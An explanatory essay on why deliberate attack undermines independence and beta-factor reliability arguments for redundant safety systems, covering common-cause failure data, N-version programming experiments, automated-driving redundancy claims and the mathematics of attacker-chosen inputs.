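# Why deliberate attack invalidates independence and beta-factor arguments for redundant systems

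## Redundant channels, common causes and the beta factor

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving one safety function to several parts of a system, so that the function survives when a part fails. Aircraft, railway signalling, reactor shutdown systems and automated cars all rely on it. To justify it, engineers estimate how often each part fails, combine the estimates, and compare the result with a target. The result depends on how often failures coincide and on the conditions the system meets in use, which a deliberate attacker may be able to choose.

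### Channels, demands and failure regions

A channel is one of several parts of a redundant system, each meant to perform the safety function alone. In a car that must brake for obstacles, for example, a camera might feed one channel, while a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, feed the other. If either channel can apply the brakes, the arrangement is 1-out-of-2, meaning it works as long as at least one channel works. A 2-out-of-3 arrangement has three channels and needs two of them, so one faulty channel can neither prevent braking nor trigger it unnecessarily.

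A demand is an occasion when the safety function must work, including the input and conditions at that time. For the car, one demand might be a cyclist crossing at dusk in light rain. Some kinds of demand occur every day and others once in a decade, and the demand distribution, P(x), gives the share of demands that are of each kind x. A channel's failure region is the set of demands on which it fails. The overlap of both channels' failure regions is the common failure region, where the whole 1-out-of-2 system fails.

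Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a reactor protection system in which each demand is a sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Nobody could list every sequence, so the failure region of a real channel, meaning the set of demands on which it fails, is mostly unknown. Failure regions also vary in shape. In an experiment they cite, Ammann and Knight took inputs on which a program had failed and tried again with slightly different ones. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0 and 99% of the time.

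Failures are either random or systematic. A random failure, such as a corroded connector, comes from physical wear or chance. A systematic failure comes from a design fault and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software has no parts to wear out, so its failures are systematic. Littlewood and colleagues argue that these failures can still have a probability because nobody can predict which demand will come next. The program's response to a given demand is fixed, so all the randomness comes from the demands. A program's probability of failure on demand is therefore the sum of P(x), the probability of demand x, over its failure region.

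### What independence promises

Two failures are independent if learning of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In that case the probability that both happen is the product of the two. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail together on

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one demand in a million. A 2-out-of-3 system built from such channels fails on about three in a million.

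Adding a second channel promises a large gain in reliability that testing the whole system could hardly demonstrate. By the calculation of Littlewood and colleagues, an engineer who wants 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 must see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. The same rule requires about 46,000 demands for one in 10,000 and 4.6 million for one in a million. If two channels fail independently, their failure probabilities can be multiplied, so testing each channel on 4,600 demands is enough to reach the one-in-a-million figure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence either, at the levels of reliability for which people want to assume it.

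### The beta-factor model

Engineers have long known that redundant hardware does not fail independently, because one shared cause can make several channels fail. This is called a common-cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of two similar valves that fail because sand in the pipe wears them out. Wear from the sand is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the two similar valves sit in the same stretch of pipe.

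The usual way to put this into the arithmetic is the beta-factor model, which Fleming proposed for nuclear power in the 1970s. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, dates it to 1974, counts 20 variants since, and calls it the most widely adopted model of common-cause failure across the nuclear, railway and process industries. It has one parameter. The beta factor, β, is the assumed fraction of a channel's failures that strike all channels at once. If a channel fails on a fraction p of demands, then βp of that is shared and (1−β)p is the channel's own. A 1-out-of-2 system fails when the shared cause strikes or when both channels fail separately on the same demand:

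P(both fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. Their sum is about 5.1 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the probability calculated by assuming independence.

The first term makes up nearly all of that sum because squaring makes the channels' separate failures negligible, so the answer is roughly β times p. In the same model, if any one channel is enough, adding a third would cut the figure from 5.09 to 5.00 in 100,000, because the shared cause disables all three. Once there are two reasonably reliable channels, the result depends on how reliable a single channel is and on the value someone chose for β.

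Users of the beta-factor model know it is crude. Rausand points out that in the model a shared cause disables either one channel or every channel, never two out of four. He also notes that because the model holds the total failure rate fixed, lowering β raises the rate of independent failures, so better protection against shared causes appears to make each channel less reliable on its own. Neither defect matters much for a 1-out-of-2 system, where the more important question is how the value of β is obtained.

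### Checklists and field data

For most systems, β comes from a checklist such as the one in Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions performed by electronic systems. An engineer answers 37 yes-or-no questions, adds up the scores, and reads β from a table. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the eight defences the questions cover: physical separation (such as two cameras in separate boxes), diversity, simplicity and maturity of design, analysis of past failures, procedures, training, control of the environment, and environmental testing. The resulting β is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the final elements, such as valves, that carry out the action.

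The same authors complain that the standard gives no basis for the individual scores. Hauge and colleagues add that the total score is insensitive, so an engineer can improve the separation between channels without changing β.

Hauge and colleagues also counted actual failures, which the checklist does not require. With staff from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications. They picked out the dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real demand, and checked which of these shared a cause. The last column below gives the values an industry handbook recommended in 2013.

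| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β from the field data | Earlier handbook β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

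The table lists only sensors and final elements, and every field value is above 10%, the upper limit of the standard's range. With β = 15%, the two channels in the earlier example fail together on about 1.5 demands in 10,000, roughly 150 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Level transmitters, one kind of process transmitter, had 54 hidden failures, 13 of which came from three common-cause events that affected nine, two and two devices. Hauge and colleagues calculate a β of 24%, 13% or 18% from these records, depending on the estimator. They also counted two valves that failed from one cause as a common-cause event when the valves served different safety functions, which raises the estimate. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause events for a given type of equipment.

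Govardhan Rao takes the opposite view, that the checklist often yields conservative values, which lead to needless complexity and cost. The SINTEF figures deserve more weight on this point, at least for oil and gas, because they are based on counted failures. Her own study of railway incidents also casts doubt on the checklist, since most of the common causes she found lay in operation, whereas the standard's defences concentrate on design.

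### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Two identical copies of a program contain identical faults, so on the same input they fail together every time. One remedy is diversity, which means deliberately making the channels different to keep them from failing together. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system votes on their outputs. Early arguments for this method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

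The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults the experiment was meant to detect. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th, which had already undergone several million tests elsewhere.

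Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases, but this happened on 1,255. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

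About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and they did not blame the specification for these shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Because the surrounding code differed, this oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but every input that caused the 37 failures also made the first program fail. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the shared mistakes.

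Knight and Leveson's experiment ruled out multiplying the programs' failure probabilities as if the programs failed independently. They cautioned that the result concerned one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. Diversity was still useful. Littlewood and colleagues report that the 2-out-of-3 systems that could be assembled from the 27 programs were on average ten times as reliable as a single program, although some of them did worse than some single programs.

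Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found the same result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the counts for 69 programs written by agents from five vendors, split equally among Pascal, Python and Rust. If failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 6 in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual counts were 426, 424 and 424. The close agreement across languages suggests that the joint failures come from the difficulty of the problem rather than from the language.

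### Why difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee turned that idea into a theorem in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller generalised it in 1989. Both results start from the difficulty function θ(x), a channel's chance of failing on demand x. For software, this is the chance that a program fails on x if it is drawn at random from all the programs a given development method might have produced.

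Suppose that two teams work in complete isolation. Then, for any one demand x, the failures of channels A and B are independent, and both fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). To get the figure for a demand that nobody knows in advance, average over the demand distribution:

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x)

Each channel's own probability of failure is an average of the same kind, QA = Σ P(x) θA(x), and likewise QB. The covariance of the two difficulty functions measures whether they rise and fall together:

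covariance = Σ P(x) (θA(x) − QA)(θB(x) − QB)

Multiplying out the brackets leaves Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x) − QA·QB. Hence

P(both fail) = QA·QB + covariance

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be QA·QB, and the covariance of θA and θB is the error in that estimate. If both teams work in the same way, θA and θB are the same function, and the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result, and it means that such teams, even if perfectly isolated, produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every demand is equally hard. A failure of the first program is evidence that the demand is hard, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

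Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system that can meet only five demands.

| Demand | P(x) | θ(x) | One program fails: P(x)θ(x) | Both fail: P(x)θ(x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| x3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| x4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| x5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

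If the two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0058², or about 0.00003. The true figure is 110 times larger. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time, which is far outside any range in the standard.

Littlewood and Miller allowed the two difficulty functions to differ, as they will when one team has to use different languages, tools or methods. The covariance can then be smaller, or even negative if what is hard for A is easy for B. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues regard negative covariance as close to a mathematical curiosity, since no one could at present justify assuming it for a real system.

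The same formula applies to hardware. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) applies it to a reactor with two protection channels and fewer than 20 types of demand. Some types need more equipment to work, which makes them harder for both channels. The channels are guaranteed to fail independently only if, for at least one of them, every type of demand is equally difficult.

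Sensors that rely on different physics can still fail together. A camera and a radar will seldom break down for the same physical reason, which is a good argument for having both. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that this argument applies to the sensors and the transmission of their signals, not to design faults in the processing behind them. For example, neither development team may have considered an overturned lorry across the road.

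### The demand distribution inside the figures

For two finished programs, the formula is simpler still. Each θ(x) is 0 or 1, and the product is 1 only inside the common failure region, so P(both fail) is the sum of P(x) over that region. If two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, their failure regions may be disjoint or may coincide. The probability that both fail can therefore lie anywhere from zero to one in 1,000, and the individual failure probabilities do not determine where in that range it falls.

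The joint probability of failure also depends on the environment where the channels operate. If the toy system moves to a site where x4 turns up ten times as often, and the harmless x1 correspondingly less often, a single program's probability of failure rises from 0.0058 to 0.034 and the joint probability from 0.0037 to 0.024, even though the programs are unchanged. Littlewood and colleagues point out that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment, and that test results carry over to real use only if the tests draw demands in the same proportions.

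The other numbers in this section also depend on P(x). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 joint failures using their random generator of radar echoes, and a different generator would have given a different count. The p in the beta-factor formula is an average over demands. SINTEF's values of β reflect the sand, salt water and maintenance habits of six Norwegian installations over three or four years. An engineer who uses any of these figures in a new safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, also assumes the distribution behind it, but an attacker who can choose x does not have to follow that distribution.

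## The view that attack belongs outside the redundancy calculation

One way to deal with an attacker who chooses x is to leave the attacker out of the calculation. On this view, a redundancy figure covers only accidents. Engineers calculate it for the demand distribution of ordinary use, and it is correct for accidents if they have measured that distribution and allowed for shared causes. Attack is a different hazard, which security engineers handle under their own standards and with their own evidence.

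Engineers more often act on this view than argue for it. Automated driving is a clear example, because engineers calculate how much testing a car needs by assuming that its redundant systems fail independently.

### Two channels, each as good as a human driver

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) sets out the calculation for a car with a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel, either of which can drive it alone. He was then an engineer at Intel and a vice president at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company. He considers accidental failures, such as mud on a camera lens or metal plates on the road that confuse the radar.

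Weast puts the chance that a human driver causes an injury accident in an hour of driving at 2 in 100,000. Suppose that each channel fails just as often and that the car crashes whenever both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is

0.00002 × 0.00002 = 0.0000000004,

or 4 in 10 billion, which is 50,000 times better than the human driver. Given independence, that sum is right.

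He then repeats the argument with the mean time between failures, the average number of hours a system runs before it fails. A human driver's figure is 50,000 hours. A car with a figure of 1 million hours would be twenty times better, but a fleet of a million such cars would still have an accident every hour, so he sets the target at 10 million. By his reckoning, two channels with 10,000 hours each easily exceed that target, because 10,000 × 10,000 is 100 million.

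The second sum depends on an unstated assumption. Hours multiplied by hours do not give hours, so the calculation also needs the length of a failure. Divide the driving time into slots of d hours, and let each failure fill one slot. A channel with a mean time between failures of M hours is down in any given slot with probability d/M, and both channels are down with probability (d/M)². Joint failures therefore come once in (M/d)² slots on average, and since each slot lasts d hours,

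mean time between joint failures = M²/d

With M = 10,000 and d = 1, this gives the 100 million hours. If failures last a ten-hour day, as they might when nobody cleans the mud off, the figure falls to 10 million, which leaves no margin over the target. If they last one second, it rises to 360 billion.

Weast also writes that the car would be 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but 100 million hours is only 2,000 times 50,000 hours. He makes a second error when he converts 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour into 30 billion miles, when the answer is 300 million. Neither error undoes the argument, because a car 2,000 times safer than a human driver would still be a great achievement, and 300 million miles is a very long way to drive without an accident.

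Weast's closest example to an attack is a driver in the next lane who intends to hit the car. Surrounded by rush-hour traffic, the car could do nothing to avoid the crash, and a car that had to rule out such crashes could never use the middle lane. Weast concludes that an automated car should guard against the reasonable and foreseeable behaviour of others, because guarding against everything they could do would make it useless. The same reasoning would exclude sensor sabotage from the redundancy calculation.

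### What the multiplication saves

The practical gain is the saving in tests that the 4,600-demand example showed, since each channel can meet a far weaker target than the whole system. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the standard formula, which works for hours as well as for distance:

test length without a failure = −ln(α)/A

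Here A is the highest acceptable failure rate, and α is the largest acceptable chance of passing a system whose true failure rate is higher than A. At 95% confidence, −ln(α) is about 3, so a developer has to observe the system running without a failure for about three times the target mean time between failures, 1/A.

Showing 100 million hours for the whole system directly would therefore take 300 million hours of driving. Showing 10,000 hours for one channel takes 30,000 hours, which a fleet of 100 cars, each driving two hours a day, would finish in five months. That agrees with the "few months" that Weast expects. He adds that any software update restarts the count, so a test that takes centuries is useless even if the developer is willing to wait.

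Mobileye still reasons this way. *True Redundancy* promises that each channel can be validated with tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges all its sensors into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye's current safety methodology page states that the probability of missing a critical object is the camera subsystem's probability of missing it multiplied by the lidar-radar subsystem's. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the arrangement in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) to carrying an iOS phone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

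Mobileye's safety case rests only partly on the redundancy calculation. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls a high mean time between failures critical but not sufficient, and also requires the developer to eliminate unreasonable risk.

A more careful form of the argument uses a weaker assumption than full independence. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They assume only that any two err together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent, for some constant c. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and reports a false one with probability at most p, the majority errs with probability at most 6cp².

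The target is one dangerous error in a billion. With c = 1, each subsystem may err about 1.3 times in 100,000, so each needs on the order of 100,000 examples, instead of a billion for the whole system. Because the subsystem error rate p enters as a square, dependence lowers the allowed p only by the square root of c. If c were 100, close to the factor of 110 in the five-demand example, each subsystem would have to err a tenth as often and would need roughly a million examples.

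Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give physical reasons to expect a modest c. Bad weather hampers a camera but not a radar, while stray metal objects hamper a radar but not a camera. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but it tends to make the camera miss objects and the lidar detect objects that are not there, and the calculation counts those two errors separately. Like β, however, c is an average over a demand distribution, which they build from recordings of many human drivers. Someone who wants to keep attack out of the figure can welcome this, because it makes clear what the figure covers.

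### Independence needs evidence first

Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, recently reviewed ways to reduce road testing under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle perceives or decides badly without any fault. Under an annex to the standard, developers may use redundancy to set weaker targets for each channel if they first analyse whether the channels share failure modes, such as the same functional deficiency, and then either rule these out or include them in the statistical model. The reviewers think that this analysis requires full knowledge of the system's internals, and that a fully independent second channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

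*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW validated a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. In its simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently and uses a cautious estimate for each one. The result is that the car fails to brake for 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

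Werling and colleagues then drop the assumption that sensors fail independently, because radar and lidar both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background and may well miss the same one. They instead estimate each sensor's performance separately for each type of scenario and model the causes that the sensors share. They mention the beta-factor model as an alternative, but point out that failures are too rare to estimate its parameter well.

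These corrections improve the accident calculation without requiring it to include an attacker. Engineers can measure how often stationary cars and fog occur in ordinary traffic, and they can reproduce the rare cases on test tracks.

### A separate discipline with its own standards

There are also good reasons to keep attack out of the calculation. The formula for test length assumes that failures arrive independently and at a constant rate. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, a study of risk assessment for industrial plants, note that the usual model based on these assumptions does not describe security failures accurately. Attacks may be absent for years and then come in large numbers once somebody publishes a method. If an engineer adds a guess about attacks to a carefully measured accident rate, the total is no more reliable than the guess.

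Safety engineers already leave other hazards, such as software faults, out of their calculations for this reason, and attack could be treated the same way. According to Werling and colleagues, there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. The standards instead prescribe development methods that become stricter as the stakes rise, and ISO 26262 reserves its numerical evaluation for random hardware failures. A software fault can be as deadly as a broken connector, but the safety case addresses it with evidence of good process and doesn't assign it a failure rate.

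The standards divide the work along these lines. The first three in the table apply to road vehicles and the other two to industry.

| Standard | Edition | Subject | Where safety and security meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Companies must maintain communication between safety and cybersecurity staff |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards from poor perception or decisions without a fault | The scope excludes cybersecurity threats |
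| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Attacks on a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | The threat analysis must rate harm to safety, alongside financial, operational and privacy harm |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 | Safety functions performed by electronic systems | The hazard analysis must cover foreseeable malevolent action, and a security threat analysis should follow |
| IEC 62443 | A series whose parts have separate dates | Attacks on industrial control systems | Operators must put safety equipment in a separate zone, or treat the whole zone as safety-related |

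Two of these standards are under revision. The third edition of ISO 26262 is still a working draft, and *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the training company Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028 as its publication date. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

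The new text of IEC 61508, whose Part 6 contains the β checklist, draws the boundary more explicitly than before. According to its scope (IEC, 2026), the series sets requirements for malevolent action only in the hazard and risk analysis. It refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for everything else, and to a technical report, IEC TR 63069, for coordination between safety and security. Some specialists dislike this arrangement. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list post from October 2022, a participant in the standard's maintenance predicted that many people would be unhappy because the draft had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity.

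Security work also produces its own evidence. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what an attacker might do to a component, rate how feasible each attack is, and record how they treat the resulting risk. ISO is about to replace its guidelines for auditing this work, which cover auditors' competence and the evidence a company must provide. So a manufacturer that leaves attack out of its redundancy calculation may still have addressed it, possibly through years of work by a different team.

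### The accident figure is not a total

The accident figure is misleading if it is read as the car's total crash risk. Saying that a car is 2,000 times safer than a human driver invites that reading, because passengers want to know how often the car will crash, whatever the cause. Suppose that attacks caused one crash in 10 million hours. Together with the one accident in 100 million hours from the redundancy calculation, that makes 11 crashes in 100 million hours, or one in about 9 million. The car would miss Weast's target of 10 million hours, even though nothing in his calculation had changed. Nobody knows the real rate of attacks, but leaving it out of the total amounts to assuming it is zero.

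Engineers can avoid the misreading by stating what they have excluded. Werling and colleagues do this for a cause other than attack when they exclude collisions that other road users cause through misconduct and that the car cannot prevent. But labelling a figure "accidents only" does not settle whether the car is safe enough to sell. Someone has to judge the accident figure and the security evidence against a single standard of acceptable risk, and the division of work does not assign that task to anyone. Under IEC 61508, for example, the hazard analysis must consider malevolent action, but engineers can calculate failure probabilities without using the result.

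Some attacks may also end up as neither team's responsibility. Werling and colleagues see possible gaps in responsibility even between the existing vehicle safety standards. If someone paints a false lane marking on a road, no component is faulty and nobody has broken into the car's electronics, so safety and security engineers could each assume the problem belongs to the other team.

The process industries also leave attack out of a formal risk calculation. In layer-of-protection analysis, which chemical plants use widely, engineers estimate how often a dangerous sequence of events will start and multiply that frequency by the probability that every protective layer fails. They compare the result with the highest tolerable frequency of the hazard. Tantawy and colleagues point out that the usual analysis counts only physical failures and treats the layers as independent. They accept independence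 for physical failures because plants keep the control system and the safety system apart, with separate sensors, computers, valves and power supplies.

Many plants nevertheless connect the two systems with a data link to exchange readings. An intruder who has taken over the control system can use the link to reach the safety system, which accepts messages from that source as genuine. The calculation then omits a term for attack from the sum, and it also multiplies the failure probabilities of two layers that an attack can make fail together.

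## The view that an attacker defeats the calculation itself

Critics of the redundancy calculation think attack undermines the calculation itself, so engineers can't solve the problem by treating attack as one more term in the crash rate and stating that they left it out. Multiplying two failure probabilities, or taking 5% of one, gives an average over the demands of ordinary use. That average doesn't apply when an attacker picks the demand, because the outcome then depends only on how both channels respond to that input.

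### Murphy's computer and Satan's

The idea is older than automated driving. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers check each other's identity. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet a disastrous flaw in one from 1982 went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped design, went unnoticed for seventeen. They explained that a protocol in effect runs on Satan's computer, because an opponent who controls the network can make the computer's answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Engineers more often program Murphy's computer, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes as one that suffers random errors and mistakes.

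In one case, a British bank's cash machines, when offline, checked a customer's PIN against an encrypted copy on the card. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. Accidental damage to the magnetic strip would almost never turn one valid account number into another while leaving the encrypted PIN intact, so the bank could have learned almost nothing about this risk by counting accidental card errors.

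Applied to redundancy, the objection is that whoever can defeat one copy of a defence will have no trouble defeating two. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give this as the main argument against trusting redundancy for security, but they found it too general. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which are meant to keep the service going as long as one of them works. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort, but if all 13 contain the same back door, defeating the other twelve takes almost no extra effort. The objection clearly holds for identical software, but it needs a further argument for a camera and a radar, because an attack that works on one may not work on the other.

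### From an average to a chosen input

The chance that two diverse channels both fail on the next demand is the product of their difficulty functions, averaged over ordinary use:

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x)

An attacker replaces P(x) with a distribution of their own. The sum is still a weighted average of θA(x)θB(x), but the attacker now sets the weights, and a weighted average is largest when all the weight falls on the largest value. The attacker's best choice is therefore a single input x*, the one for which θA(x)θB(x) is highest, and only one term of the sum remains:

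P(both fail, given x*) = θA(x*) θB(x*)

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent result for testing learned control programs. To see a failure as soon as possible, a tester who knows how likely each starting condition is to cause one should keep trying the most likely condition.

The attacker's gain depends on how much θ varies. If a connector corrodes at the same rate whatever is on the road, its θ is constant, and choosing the traffic scene gains the attacker nothing. For design faults, θ varies greatly. With two finished programs, θA(x*)θB(x*) is 1 for any x* in their common failure region, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

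The toy system with five demands shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the demand, and how much knowledge adds to that gain. Its difficulty figures come from four possible programs, which a team writes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The first program fails on x2 and x4, the second and third fail on x3 and x4, and the fourth fails only on x5. An attacker who knows only the difficulty function sends x4 and defeats two independently written programs with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.0037 for a random demand.

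An attacker who has obtained both finished programs can search directly for an input on which both fail. Such an input exists if both programs fail on x4 or both fail on x5, which has probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In the remaining 42% of cases, no input defeats the pair.

An attacker who knows which input triggers a fault can exploit it immediately, however rarely the fault causes failures in ordinary use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. A reliability engineer planning for ordinary use can reasonably leave such faults alone. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing 100 of them prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

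*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether any input makes a program fail, from reliability estimation, which measures how likely such an input is. In its example of a simple safety monitor, the monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. These make up about 0.57% of its traffic, so the monitor is at least 99.43% reliable even if it fails on all of them. This bound is useful for ordinary traffic but gives no assurance against an attacker who can choose the inputs.

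### What happens to beta

The beta factor changes in the same way. For two channels, the fraction of A's failures that B shares is

P(B fails, given that A fails) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x) / Σ P(x) θA(x)

When all the weight is on x*, θA(x*) cancels and leaves θB(x*), which is 1 for a deterministic fault in the common failure region. Whenever the attacker makes A fail, B then fails too, so the effective β is 100%.

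An attacker can have this effect without controlling every demand. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each channel fails on one ordinary demand in 1,000 and that β is 5%. Now suppose an attacker chooses some of the demands and always picks them from the common failure region.

| Share of demands the attacker chooses | A fails, per 100,000 demands | Both fail, per 100,000 demands | Effective β |
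|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.1 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 15 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 105 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,099 | 1,005 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,090 | 10,005 | 99% |
| All | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

The channels are the same in every row, and an engineer using the IEC 61508 checklist would get the same β each time. But β depends on the demand distribution as well as the system, so a value for one distribution stops being valid when that distribution changes. Here, one chosen demand in 1,000 is enough to raise β tenfold, because the channels' own failures are so rare that a few deliberate failures soon outnumber them.

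Zhao writes that reliability claims complement security arguments but do not replace them. Engineers who leave attacks out of the redundancy calculation agree. They can accept the whole derivation, since their figure remains correct for accidents, but if they do, they cannot use the accident β for the same system under attack, even as a rough guess.

### Why independence guarantees a target

Separating the channels better does not justify multiplying their failure probabilities under attack. Even if design faults made the channels fail independently, they would still share a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

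Suppose two finished channels each either always fail or always work on a given demand, and their probabilities of failure, QA and QB, are both above zero. If the channels fail independently, then P(both fail) = QA·QB, which is also above zero. That probability would be zero if no demand made both channels fail, so a proof of independence also proves that at least one input defeats both.

The proof does not cover failures caused by chance rather than by the input. For example, two connectors can corrode independently even if no traffic scene would break both.

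To have no common failure at all, B must always work where A fails, which is the most extreme form of negative dependence. Littlewood and Strigini write that independence is clearly not the optimum for diverse channels, and that the best result is for one to succeed in every circumstance where the other fails. For accidents, one joint failure in a million demands is nearly as good as none. The difference matters greatly against an attacker, who may seek out the one demand that defeats both channels. However, Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could yet justify assuming negative dependence for a real system.

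### A million inputs

How likely is an overlap if the failures are scattered at random? Imagine a system with a million equally likely inputs, and let each channel fail on 1,000 of them, chosen at random and separately for the two channels. Each of A's 1,000 failures has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a failure of B too, so the expected number of common inputs is

1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1

The number of inputs that defeat both channels varies from one pair of channels to the next. The chance that none of B's failures coincide with A's is about 0.999^1,000, or 37%. In the other 63% of cases, at least one input defeats both channels, and an attacker who can try all million inputs will find it. A random demand defeats both with probability one in a million, averaged over all the ways the failures might fall. The attacker is therefore about 630,000 times as likely as a random demand to defeat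 the same system.

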